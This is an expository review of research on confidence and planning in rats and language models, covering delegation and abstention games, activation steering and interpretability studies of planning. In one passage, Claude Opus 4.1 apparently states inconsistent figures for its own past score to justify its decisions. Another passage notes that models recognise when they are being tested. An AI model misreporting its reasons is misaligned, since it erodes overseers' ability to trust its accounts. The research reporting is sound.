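Lak and colleagues then inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex in four of the rats with muscimol. The rats classified odours as accurately as before and waited as long on average. But they waited less after correct answers and longer after errors, so their waiting times became a much poorer guide to whether they had answered correctly. A rat that had lost interest in the water would have waited less after both. In three other rats, the drug reached tissue outside the target area and had no detectable effect on accuracy or waiting.

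The samples are small, but the separation between accuracy and confidence is better evidence than a change in how often animals decline trials. Lak and colleagues compare this result with an experiment in which inactivating the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain, made monkeys decline more trials without making their judgements less accurate. Those monkeys might have declined more trials because they became less willing to take risks or less attentive.

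Lak and colleagues, however, think other areas probably compute confidence together with the choice and pass it to the orbitofrontal cortex. If so, the drug may have stopped the confidence signal from affecting how long the rats waited without removing it from the brain.

### What a confidence signal represents

| Study | What researchers could decode | What they showed to depend on the area |
|---|---|---|
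| Johnson | Places ahead of the rat | Nothing, because he did not intervene |
| Miller and colleagues (2017) | Nothing, because they did not record | The pattern of choices associated with planning |
| Miller and colleagues (2022) | Expected reward | Learning from outcomes |
| Kepecs and colleagues | Confidence in a choice of odour | Nothing, because they did not intervene |
| Kiani and Shadlen | The choice and its certainty | Nothing, because they did not intervene |
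| Lak and colleagues | Nothing, because they did not record | Waiting according to confidence |

Hasz and Redish did not record from the brain or intervene on it, so their study supports neither kind of claim about it. None of the studies shows that a signal represents the animal's own state. This matters less for deliberation than for metacognition, where the main dispute is whether animals represent their own states, because a planner has to represent possible outcomes but need not represent itself as planning.

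In Lak and colleagues' experiment, the confidence signal varies with how strongly the smell favours one port, how likely water is to arrive and how likely the rat's judgement is to be right. Researchers could separate some of these by rewarding every correct choice of the right-hand port but only half the correct choices of the left-hand port, without changing the odours. If the signal halved at the left-hand port while the rat remained just as accurate, it would be tracking the chance of water rather than the chance of being correct.

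In *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Masset, Ott and colleagues argue for a stricter requirement, that a confidence signal supporting metacognition should be the same whatever the source of the information and should guide more than one kind of behaviour. They report that the orbitofrontal signal is general in both ways. A signal that is the same for sounds and smells does not represent a particular smell, but it could still represent how likely the animal is to receive water.

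No experiment of this kind can show whether a signal represents "the left port is the correct one" or "my judgement that it is the left port is correct", because whenever the rat has judged that it is the left port, both are true or both are false. Choosing between them requires a theory of what makes a signal represent one thing rather than another. If a signal represents whatever it varies with most closely, the two descriptions fit equally well. Many philosophers instead think that what a signal represents depends on its function. On that view, a signal that only determines how long a rat waits for water may be about the water. A signal that also leads the rat to smell the mixture again when its first impression was poor is more plausibly about the rat's own perception.

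## What do bets, delegation and abstention reveal about AI systems?

Researchers needed behavioural tests for monkeys and infants because neither can describe their own minds. Language models, which learn to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing, can describe an inner life fluently whether or not they have one, because their training text contains many such descriptions. When a model writes "I'm not sure about this one", the sentence may depend on an internal signal that its answer is unreliable, or the model may only have learned that people often write this after certain kinds of questions.

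Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, borrowed an approach from animal research. He set aside what models write about themselves and tested whether their choices depend on how likely the models are to answer correctly. This only partly avoids the problem with self-reports, because a model's choice to decline a question is still text, which the model could produce by imitating what a person would do with a hard question.

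### The Delegate Game

Ackerman first gave each model a baseline test of difficult science questions from GPQA and factual questions from SimpleQA, using multiple-choice and short-answer versions of each set. He recorded whether the model answered each question correctly and, where the developer made them available, the probabilities it gave to the possible answers.

In the game, the model has an imaginary teammate. The prompt first shows 50 other questions and whether the teammate got each one right. The model then sees a question from the baseline test and either answers it or delegates it to the teammate. Its instructions are to get as many questions right as possible for the team.

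The payoffs avoid a problem that affects many wagers because both options offer the same prize and neither carries a loss, as in Dienes and Seth's loss-free gamble. If the teammate is right 40 per cent of the time, the model should delegate whenever its own chance of being right is below 40 per cent.

Ackerman then checked whether models delegated a larger share of the questions they had got wrong in the baseline test than of those they had got right. A model could do this without using any information about its own answers, just by delegating questions that look hard. Suppose 100 questions look hard and 100 look easy, and the model would answer 30 of the hard-looking questions and 70 of the easy-looking ones correctly. It delegates 60 per cent of the hard-looking questions and 20 per cent of the easy-looking ones, choosing at random within each group. On average, it would then delegate 48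 per cent of the questions it would get wrong and 32 per cent of those it would get right.

To deal with this, Ackerman calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two things vary together after allowing for other factors. In the example, the partial correlation would be zero. He allowed for factors such as a question's subject, length and answer type and, for GPQA, human ratings of its difficulty. Where he had a model's probabilities, he also asked the model what percentage of college-educated people would get the question right, and allowed for its estimate.

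Many models still delegated more of the questions they had got wrong. But the partial correlation did not exceed 0.3 for any of the 17 models on any of the four question sets, and few models showed the effect on all four. More recent models generally did better.

A model could use its confidence perfectly and still show a correlation of only 0.3 between answering and being right. Suppose its confidence is high on half the questions, where it gets 65 per cent right, and low on the rest, where it gets 35 per cent right. If it answers all the high-confidence questions and delegates the others, the correlation is exactly 0.3.

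Ackerman therefore also compared delegation with entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability across the possible answers. With four answers, entropy is 2 bits if each gets 25 per cent, and about 0.24 bits if one gets 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each. Most of the models that return probabilities delegated more when their entropy had been high in the baseline test, and the partial correlation was nearly 0.5 for the best model. This is better evidence of a confidence signal, because it doesn't depend on how well the signal predicts correct answers.

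But a simple process could produce the same correlation. In the ordinary multiple-choice game, the model picks one output from the answer letters and the option to delegate. Suppose it picks the strongest, and delegating always has a strength of 3. If one answer has a strength of 5, the model gives that answer. If the two strongest answers have strengths of only 2.5 and 2.4, it delegates. Smith and colleagues' simulated animal declined to answer by the same process.

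Ackerman addressed this with a version in which the model first outputs only its decision to answer or delegate, so no answer letter competes with delegating. If the model decides to answer, it sees the question again. The models he tried generally still delegated more when their entropy had been high, but the effect was smaller. Competition between responses may therefore have produced part of the original effect, though Ackerman notes that the awkward format may also have confused the models.

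The models made poor use of whatever signal they had. If a model delegates the right questions, its team should score higher than either member alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did, with gains of 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. All the models came out between February 2024 and August 2025, so these results don't show what the newest systems can do.

### The Second Chance Game

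Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can predict what it would answer, not just whether it would be right. The model sees a question from the baseline test again, without its earlier answer. Ackerman tells it, truthfully or not, that this answer was wrong and asks for a different one. To succeed reliably, the model has to predict what it would have answered and avoid it.

Models sometimes change their answers without good reason, so Ackerman compared the results with those from a neutral prompt, which says only that the earlier response was lost in transmission. A model that changes 20 per cent of its answers after the neutral prompt and 50 per cent after the prompt that calls them wrong scores 0.375, because the rate rose by 30 percentage points out of a possible 80. Many models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

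A model could raise its score by choosing at random, choosing an implausible answer or making its choices noisier, none of which requires it to anticipate its own answer. Random choice does not explain the results, because the models that changed their answers more than usual were also right more often than chance on questions they had previously got wrong. Most of these models also tended to switch to the answer they had ranked second in the baseline test, which choosing implausible answers does not explain. Several models' choices did become noisier, and only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both multiple-choice sets.

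The instruction might also simply weaken whichever answer is strongest. If a model gives A 90 per cent and B 5 per cent, A will probably still win, but if it gives A 45 per cent and B 40, B will probably win. Such a model would switch more often when it was uncertain, usually to its second choice.

All the models Ackerman could check changed their answers more often when their entropy had been high. A model that could predict its own answers should do the opposite, because an answer it was certain to give would be the easiest to avoid. Ackerman concludes that the models at least simulate themselves differently from people. They may not be simulating themselves at all, since a model can weaken its strongest answer without predicting what it would have said.

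### Measuring confidence before offering a way out

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) studied abstention in four phases, mainly in GPT-4o. It used Gemma 3 27B for experiments that required changing a model's internal activity.

In the first phase, the model answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four options and no way to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues used the probability it gave to its chosen answer as a measure of its confidence. GPT-4o's raw probabilities were much too extreme, so the researchers rescaled them using another 1,000 questions. For example, odds of 60 to 1 between two answers became about 2.7 to 1. Measuring confidence in this phase prevented the option to abstain from affecting the measurement.

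In the second phase, GPT-4o saw the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining, and a false warning that some might have no correct answer. It abstained on 57 per cent of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted when it would abstain much better than the question's wording, how easily related text turned up on Wikipedia, or how often GPT-4o got the question right across 20 runs. It was about equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77 per cent.

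Abstaining did not improve GPT-4o's accuracy much. In the first phase, it got 637 of 1,000 questions right, or 64 per cent. In the second, it answered 434 and got 300 of them right, or 69 per cent. If its preferred answers had stayed the same, it would have been right on 337 of the 566 questions it declined, or 60 per cent. Its abstentions depended on its confidence, but they did not predict well whether it would have been right.

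In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma's internal activity. From the questions Gemma had answered correctly, they chose 25 on which it strongly favoured its best answer over abstaining and 25 on which it hardly did. They subtracted the average activity on the second group from the average on the first, then added the resulting pattern to Gemma's activity, or subtracted it, as Gemma worked on 500 other questions. Gemma normally abstained on 28 per cent of these. Adding the pattern at full strength reduced the abstention rate to 7 per cent, and subtracting the pattern raised the rate to 66.5 per cent.

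In the last phase, GPT-4o was told to answer only if its confidence was above a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. It abstained more often as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions it would decline. But it did not follow the instruction accurately. When its confidence was 80 per cent, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46 per cent.

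Gemma rarely abstained when given the prompt used for GPT-4o, so Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 rewordings and used the one that made Gemma abstain most reliably at the highest threshold. If they had tried only the original wording, they might have concluded that Gemma could not use its confidence to decide when to abstain.

### What the intervention on Gemma shows

The intervention shows that a pattern of activity inside Gemma affects whether it abstains, even when the question and instructions stay the same. It is less clear that the pattern represents confidence.

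Kumaran and colleagues chose the two groups of questions by subtracting Gemma's probability of abstaining from its probability for the best answer, so the groups differed in both. In one group, Gemma gave its best answer an average probability of 64 per cent and abstaining 12 per cent. In the other, the averages were 29 and 27 per cent. The pattern might represent how sure Gemma is of its answer, or only an inclination to answer instead of abstaining, and either would change how often it abstains.

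Kumaran and colleagues' statistical analysis does not settle this. They attribute about 67 per cent of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to answering, and 26 per cent to a change in how Gemma turns confidence into a choice. But Gemma always gave the most probable response, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than its most probable answer. They measured the shift as the change in the difference between those two probabilities. This measure was almost bound to predict abstention, because that difference determines whether Gemma abstains.

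The experiment has the same weakness as the pulvinar experiment, which changed only how often monkeys declined. A test modelled on Lak and colleagues' rat experiment would disrupt the pattern without changing the overall rate of abstention, to see whether Gemma's abstentions stopped tracking its confidence.

Researchers could also derive the pattern from the first phase, when Gemma could not abstain, and test whether it affects abstention later. Kumaran and colleagues had a reason for using the second phase, since researchers usually derive such patterns from the setting where they will apply them. They found that Gemma's activity just before it answered in the first phase accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in its confidence. Gemma's confidence could therefore be decoded before it was able to abstain, but this does not show that it later used the same activity to decide whether to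 abstain.

Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to rate its confidence in words after seeing its own answer. These ratings were a worse guide to accuracy than the probabilities, but they helped to predict abstention in all four models after allowing for the probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the models may evaluate their answers separately from producing them, but accept that the results could have other explanations. A model might instead be more cautious about some topics, and so both rate its confidence lower and abstain more often on them. This would explain why the ratings could predict abstention without being a good guide to accuracy.

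### Do different formats agree?

If betting, declining and delegating all depend on one confidence signal, a model that bets low on a question should also tend to decline it. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tested models from eight developers. Each model was asked the same question in five formats, each time in a new conversation.

| Format | Payoffs in the prompt | Choice that earns the most points |
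|---|---|---|
| Betting | Win or lose a stake of 1 to 10 | Bet 10 if the answer is more likely right than wrong, otherwise 1 |
| Opting out | 3 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, 1 for skipping | Answer if the chance of being right is above 50% |
| Choosing a difficulty | Hard question 5 or −3, easy question 1 or 0 | Take the hard question if the chance of getting it right is above about 49% (when the chance on the easy one is 90%) |
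| Using tools or asking for help | None | Not defined |
| Hedging in a free answer | None | Not defined |

For each of the eight models with enough data, Wang calculated the average correlation across the ten pairs of formats. It ranged from 0.36 for DeepSeek-R1 to −0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was 0.11 or less for six of the eight models. The formats therefore agreed very little for most of the models, although Wang takes the results as evidence of genuine agreement.

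A model can have a confidence signal even when agreement between the formats is low. If each format correlates 0.3 with the same signal and the formats have nothing else in common, they will correlate only 0.09 with each other. The payoffs can also hide a signal. A model whose confidence stays between 55 and 95 per cent should always bet 10 and never skip, so neither format would show how its confidence varies.

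Low agreement between formats undermines any claim that a single format measures "the model's metacognition". A researcher who used only bets might rank the models differently from one who used only refusals, and neither ranking would be much help in predicting how the models behave in other situations. High agreement would not be conclusive either, since a model that reacted only to how hard a question looked could be cautious about the same questions in every format.

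Changing the format can change a model's answers. Llama 3.3 70B was right on 50 per cent of questions when it answered freely and 77 per cent when it also had to bet. Wang interprets such differences as overconfidence, but they compare two accuracy scores and don't measure confidence. They make the formats harder to compare, because a model may bet on one answer and give another when it answers freely.

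*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026), another preprint by an independent researcher, reports tests of newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The battery has 524 items in six tasks. In five of the tasks, the model answers a question, then chooses whether to keep or withdraw its answer and whether to bet on it. The main measure is how much more often a model withdraws wrong answers than right ones.

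On average, eight of the 20 models withdrew wrong answers at least 15 percentage points more often than correct ones. Five others, including several Gemini models, kept nearly all their answers. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91 and 99 per cent of its answers, although it was right every time on four of the five tasks. Cacioli's analysis is mainly of withdrawals, so it does not show how closely they agreed with the bets.

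Some of the differences between models depend on very few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, at 39 points, partly because of a 93-point difference on a task about comparing magnitudes. Its accuracy on that task implies that it got only 2 of the 88 questions wrong. Withdrawing both wrong answers and 6 of the 86 right ones would produce a difference of that size. Without this task, its average would be 26.

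Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, object more generally to comparing models without accounting for how well they perform the task. They therefore measured metacognitive efficiency, as researchers do with people. When the task was to detect whether "the" was missing from a sentence, GPT-5 was more than twice as sensitive as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, but its metacognitive efficiency was not conclusively higher.

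In Cacioli's sixth task, the model chooses before answering whether to answer directly for full credit, get a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Answering directly is the best choice whenever the model is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, because even a hint that guarantees the right answer earns only half credit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6 per cent of the time. Cacioli describes them as monitoring their answers without regulating their behaviour, but a model that gets most questions right should rarely ask for a hint, just as Foote and Crystal's rats had little reason to decline a test.

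Across the 20 models, the correlation between withdrawing wrong answers and answering directly was 0.17, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.57. That interval is compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one. Cacioli accepts that the sample is too small to establish that the two abilities are independent, and relies more on individual models that did well on one measure and badly on the other. The payoffs weaken that argument too, because they can give a model a good reason to answer nearly everything directly.

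### Questions that people find hard

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people find difficult. It could decline a question about an obscure patent because people usually don't know such things, even if it has memorised the answer. Laboratory animals don't have this kind of information, so the controls from animal research do not rule out this explanation.

Ackerman's results suggest that models rely heavily on signs of difficulty when deciding whether to delegate a question. These signs, including the models' own estimates of how people would do, often predicted delegation as well as or better than the models' entropy or past accuracy. Nearly 30 per cent of the question features that predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than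 average at them.

The teammate seems to help a little. When Ackerman replaced the teammate with an option to pass, and models gained a point for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer, their choices depended more on how hard they estimated people would find the question. Perhaps comparing itself with a particular teammate makes a model rely less on what people in general would find hard.

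His control for human difficulty could correct too little or too much. The models chose from seven broad ranges, such as 20 to 40 per cent, so their estimates may not capture everything they have learned about what people find hard. But a model might also use its own uncertainty to estimate how people would do, in which case controlling for the estimate would remove part of a real confidence signal.

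Kumaran and colleagues' controls are weaker on this point. They measured difficulty by GPT-4o's own success rate, not people's. Their measures of wording would pick up some differences in topic, but those measures kept only 23 per cent of the variation in the original measurements. GPT-4o's abstentions could therefore depend partly on how hard people would find a question.

A more direct test would compare two models with similar accuracy. If a model's own confidence predicts its refusals better than the other model's confidence does, cues available to both cannot easily explain the difference. Ackerman notes that other researchers already define introspection in terms of information that only the model has. Even this test would not rule out every other explanation, because developers may have trained a model to recognise the kinds of question it usually gets wrong.

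### Trained habits of answering and deferring

After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its responses. This further training can make the model more or less willing to defer, whatever its confidence. Ackerman tested four OpenAI models that could either answer a question or delegate it to a teammate, using two question sets, each in two formats. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the model answered significantly more often than it should have, given its own accuracy and the teammate's. Some models were very reluctant to delegate even when the teammate had got all 50 earlier questions right. Ackerman thinks this reluctance may explain GPT-5's poor results.

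Such a model could have a good confidence signal and still fail the test, as a monkey might if it disliked the movement for declining. DeepSeek R1's withdrawals may show the opposite habit. Cacioli suggests that its long written reasoning raises enough doubts to make it withdraw by default. But this cannot be true of all models that reason at length before answering, because one of the Qwen models also does so and kept nearly all its answers.

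Asking a model for its reasons may not reveal such habits reliably. When Ackerman let Claude Opus 4.1 respond freely in the Delegate Game, the model often explained its decision by comparing its own earlier score with its teammate's. It put its own score at 22 per cent in one response and 64 per cent in another, and seemed to adjust the figure to fit its decision. People also invent reasons for their choices, but the invention is unusually easy to see here.

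Wang tried giving models accurate information about their weaknesses. Each task required skills in two subjects, and Wang recorded how often the models attempted a part in one of their weaker subjects and got it wrong. This happened 60.0 per cent of the time at first, and 60.5 per cent when the prompt included the model's own scores by subject. The rate fell to 51.4 per cent when the prompt also told the model to use the scores, and to 14.3 per cent when an external system used them to decide what the model could attempt.

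The last fall was largely a result of the test's design, because a model cannot fail at a task it does not attempt. The first two results are more informative. Having the scores made no detectable difference until the models were told to act on them, so a model may fail to defer even when it has information about its weaknesses.

### Stakes that exist only in the prompt

Persaud's case for betting was that money gives people a reason to reveal what they know. Rats also have a stake in their bets, because they can eat the pellets they win. A language model has no comparable incentive, since usually nothing happens to it whether it wins or loses points in a prompt. Its bet may therefore be just another way of writing down a confidence rating.

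Researchers can partly check whether a model is trying to maximise its points by looking at how it bets. In Wang's betting format, a model that maximised its points would almost never stake anything between 1 and 10. A model that bets 7 when it is 70 per cent sure is using the bet as a confidence rating. Its bets may still be informative, but they would have no clear advantage over asking the model how confident it is.

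Descriptions of risk affect what models do. Servajean and Servajean had three models judge, for example, whether a sentence was positive or negative, and varied whether the prompt described one of the two answers as risky. If wrongly calling a sentence positive is nine times as bad as wrongly calling it negative, a model should say "positive" only when it is more than 90 per cent sure. All three models shifted their decisions away from the answer described as risky.

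A shift in a model's answers after a warning does not by itself show that the model used its uncertainty, because it might just give the risky answer less often. Suppose a model answers "positive" for 84 per cent of positive sentences and 16 per cent of negative ones. If a warning makes it switch a fifth of its "positive" answers at random, these figures fall to 67 and 13 per cent. In signal detection theory, this looks like greater caution about answering "positive", but random switching would also reduce the model's sensitivity from about 2.0 to 1.6. A model that raised its threshold, and so switched only its doubtful answers, would stay just as sensitive. Even then, the model might be representing only uncertainty about the sentence, and not its own judgement.

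Developers could give a model's bets real consequences by training it on the results, so that good bets changed its later behaviour. But the model might then learn which kinds of question to avoid, as an animal might during thousands of rewarded trials. Researchers would have to test it on unfamiliar kinds of question, including some that look easy but it usually gets wrong, and some that look hard but it usually gets right.

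## Does planning by a language model show deliberation?

Researchers use "planning" for three things in language models. The first is a correct plan in the model's output, such as a list of moves that solves a puzzle. The second is written reasoning, the text that many recent models produce before they answer. The third is an internal representation of a later step that influences earlier ones, as when a model picks a rhyming word and then writes the line that ends with it. A model can have any of these without the others. For example, it might reproduce a correct plan from its training text, or write pages of reasoning that have no effect on its answer.

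A replanning test directly measures only the plan in the output. Suppose an experimenter tells a model which rooms lead to which and where the money is, then says that two corridors have swapped destinations. If the model chooses the right starting room, it has combined the old information with the new, which a learner relying on a stored value for each room could not do. It may have worked out the route in writing or internally. The experimenter can rule out written reasoning by making the model answer immediately, but would still have to look inside the model to find out whether it had represented the route.

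Language models are easier to test than rats in one respect. A model normally does no processing between prompts, so it cannot use that time to update its values by replay, as a Dyna learner does. But the whole description of the rooms is still in the prompt when the model chooses, so a correct choice doesn't show that it has learned a map.

### Detours, blocks and familiar problems

Ida Momennejad had compared how people respond to the two kinds of change. In 2023 she and her colleagues gave eight language models similar problems in a set of tests called CogEval. The models often proposed routes that did not exist or went in loops. Those models are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about current models.

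*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a newer test of "dynamic planning", which it defines as planning actions based on the environment and adapting as the environment changes. It adapts its problems from PlanBench, an earlier collection. In the paper's example, the model reads how a set of coloured blocks is arranged and what the goal is, then has to write a plan. Nothing changes after the model has made its plan, so an item like this tests planning but not replanning.

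Li and colleagues tested 18 models and compared them with 36 people on a smaller set of questions. The median model did better than people on situational awareness, the category that includes planning. But they report that, among the individual abilities, the median model beat people only at recognising whether it was being tested or used for real, so the category score is not evidence that a typical model plans better than people.

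A model may also solve a block puzzle because its training text contained many similar ones. Suppose that a model that has memorised typical solutions would solve 90 per cent of standard puzzles but 20 per cent of altered ones, while a model that plans would also solve 90 per cent of standard puzzles but 80 per cent of altered ones. If the two explanations look equally probable at first, a correct solution to a standard puzzle does not change their probabilities, but a correct solution to an altered puzzle raises the probability of planning to 80 per cent.

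Experimenters can replace the names of a puzzle's blocks and moves with nonsense words while keeping the solution the same. A failure is then hard to interpret, because the strange words may also make the rules harder to follow. Experimenters can also change a rule so that the usual solution no longer works, for instance by forbidding red blocks on top of blue ones. If a model can predict the effect of each single move but still gives the old solution, it is probably relying on a familiar pattern.

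### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best-known evidence of internal planning comes from a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a model could do this. The model could improvise the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

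Lindsey and colleagues examined the model's features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular words or ideas. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. The model normally ended the line with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended with "a powerful habit" instead.

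The intervention matters because researchers can often predict what a model will write without showing that it has a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its later outputs would be easy to predict from its internal activity, but counting this way requires no planning.

Deliberation requires some assessment of outcomes. Two possible rhymes were active in Claude at once, which looks a little like considering options, but the experiment does not show that the model compared the lines they would lead to. Researchers could test for this by asking for a couplet with no animals in it. If the "rabbit" features became active at the line break and then faded before the model began to write, that would be some evidence that it had considered the word and rejected it.

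### Two criteria for planning

Nainani and colleagues turned the couplet result into two criteria for planning. Both concern tokens, the words and parts of words that a model produces one at a time. First, a feature must encode a future token, meaning that the token is among those it most strongly promotes. Second, suppressing the feature early must change the next token, change at least one token between that and the future one, and remove the future token from the text. If a feature encodes a token but affects it only just before the model writes it, they classify the model as improvising.

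Given the carrot line, Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features met both criteria, and the features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word. Both models produced a rhyme, but apparently by different methods, which a test of the poems alone could not have distinguished.

Nainani and colleagues also studied 60 short programming tasks that Gemma had solved. They could classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one task, the model had to arrange digits to make the largest possible number, and its program began by sorting them with the command "digits.sort()". A feature for "sort" was active before the model wrote "digits". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model's new program began differently, never sorted the digits and failed.

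Another of Nainani and colleagues' examples is less convincing. The task was to write a program that calculates tetrahedral numbers (1, 4, 10, 20 and so on), using the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. They traced a plan to write the "2" in this formula to a feature active at the word "find", near the start of the prompt. But Gemma processes text from left to right, and the name of the number presumably came after "find", so the model's processing at that word could not have depended on which formula was needed. Suppressing the feature did change the program, but perhaps by disturbing something other than a plan.

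The researchers then tested a version of Gemma without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign, and the minus-sign features led it to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model produced the right formula. If both sets of features were plans, the model failed because it followed the wrong plan, but a test that counted only correct answers would have recorded a failure to plan.

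### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen use a similar definition. They say a model plans if it has an internal representation that causes it to write a particular later word and earlier words that suit it. They tested this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. In a second task, there were five dogs and four went away, so the model should write that there "is" one.

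They compared five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. All five wrote "a" in more than 80 per cent of the sentences that needed it, but only the largest did as well with "an". The smallest always chose "a". Overall accuracy could hide this failure, because a model that always wrote "a" would score 70 per cent if 70 of 100 sentences needed it. On the dog problems, models below 14 billion parameters could work out the number but produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

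Switching off the features for "accountant" and similar words made the models less likely to write "an". Multiplying those features by five made "an" more likely in sentences where the models had got the article wrong. The effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen held the models' other features fixed, so the "accountant" features seem to promote "an" partly through other features concerned with choosing an article. A model might still treat "an accountant" as a single stock phrase, but Hanna and Ameisen think this is much less plausible for "is 1".

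The models planned less when they completed couplets. The larger models represented the sound they needed to rhyme with, such as "-ayed", at the end of the first line and used it near the end of the second. When the researchers replaced this sound with another, the models often switched to the new rhyme, and the words before it changed too. But the changed words did not help set up the new rhyme. With the new sound still imposed, the models were about as likely to produce that rhyme after their original wording as after the changed wording.

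Hanna and Ameisen chose tasks that the models had probably met in training, and think models learn to plan separately for different tasks. Planning also increased with model size, so weak planning in a model with 14 billion parameters is a poor guide to planning in the largest models now in use. Even when models succeed at the article task, their success is weak evidence of deliberation, because fluent English speakers often say "an" before "accountant" without considering any alternatives.

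### Plans that shift as the text grows

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, try to explain why models seem to plan only a short way ahead. They suggest that at each moment a model has expectations about the whole of the rest of its response, which follow Bayes' rule:

P(continuation | text so far) ∝ P(text so far | continuation) × P(continuation).

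The last term is the model's prior, which is the weight it gives each continuation in this kind of task before it takes account of the particular text. Yan and colleagues argue that a prompt written by a person differs subtly from the model's own way of writing, so it fits many continuations about equally well and the prior has more influence. As the model adds its own text, that text favours some continuations more strongly. Suppose the prior favours continuation A over B by 4 to 1, and the prompt favours B by only 2 to 1. The model starts out favouring A by 2 to 1. If the text it then adds favours B by 4 to 1, it ends up favouring B by 2 to 1. A researcher who decoded the plan at the start would therefore expect A, but the model would go on to favour B.

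To test this, Yan and colleagues had two models guess the heights of 60 British adults, one after another, and repeated this from 69 starting heights. Numbers further ahead were harder to predict from the models' internal activity. But predictions of the third number ahead improved as the sequence went on, eventually accounting for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in one model and almost all of it in the other. They take this as a sign that the plans had settled. The models might instead have fallen into a repeating pattern, which would make later numbers predictable without any plan, as with the model that counts in twos.

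In a second experiment, the models read 64 numbers drawn at random from a bell curve and continued the sequence with 64 of their own. They then started again with only their own numbers as examples. If Yan and colleagues are right, the first new number should be less biased the second time. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 the first time and 9.4 the second, as predicted. But when the true average was 30, it went from 29.4 to 33.7, further from the true average. The other model, Qwen, showed no statistically significant change at any of the seven averages tested.

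### Gathering evidence and using it

In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) studied written reasoning with a game that separates gathering evidence from drawing a conclusion. One of four buttons shows red 90 per cent of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons unavailable in any round, and then says which button is biased.

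Suppose a player presses button A three times and sees red each time. The probability of this is 0.9³ = 0.729 if A is the biased button and 0.5³ = 0.125 if it is not. Each button starts with a 25 per cent chance of being the biased one, so A's chance rises to 0.729/(0.729 + 3 × 0.125), or 66 per cent. If the next press shows green, it falls to 28 per cent.

The researchers measured how much players' win rates fell because they drew poor conclusions and how much because they gathered poor evidence. In an invented example, a player wins 50 per cent of games. She would have won 65 per cent if she had drawn the best conclusion from the evidence she collected, and a near-optimal player that also chose its own evidence would have won 75 per cent. She therefore loses 15 percentage points by drawing poor conclusions and 10 by gathering poor evidence.

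The 46 people who finished the experiment won about 61 per cent of their games, roughly the same as GPT-5 mini, the best model. Extended written reasoning greatly improved the models' conclusions but only slightly improved their choice of buttons. The best reasoning models drew conclusions as well as people, and sometimes better, but the top quarter of people were much better at gathering evidence. Longer games helped only the models that reasoned at length, so the others apparently made little use of the extra evidence.

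Choosing which button to press is closer to deliberation than making the final judgement is, because a good player has to consider what each press might reveal. Written reasoning helped less with this choice, but there may have been less room for improvement, since the models differed much less in how well they gathered evidence than in how well they used it.

### Knowing when to stop

In 2025 de Varda and colleagues reported that, across seven reasoning tasks, reasoning models write more on problems that take people longer. An agent can slow down on hard problems for many reasons, so the finding might not mean that the models deliberate as people do. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the data to compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem.

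On a set of visual puzzles, the models' reasoning was somewhat longer on puzzles that took people longer, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.30. But people's successful attempts at a given puzzle took about 27 per cent longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were about 26 per cent longer than their successful ones. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so this compares models that solved a puzzle with models that did not, and cannot show what one model would do on repeated attempts. The pattern was similar on intuitive reasoning problems. On a relational reasoning task, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Han-yu Wang analysed them separately, but each model made only five to eight errors.

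An agent that deliberates well should keep thinking only while it expects to gain more than it loses. Suppose it earns 10 points for a solution and loses half a point for another minute of thought. A minute that raises the chance of success from 40 to 50 per cent is worth taking, because it adds one point on average. A minute that raises it only to 42 per cent adds 0.2 points, so the agent should stop. Han-yu Wang suggests that people often stop when they no longer expect to make progress, though some of those who failed had also worked for a long time.

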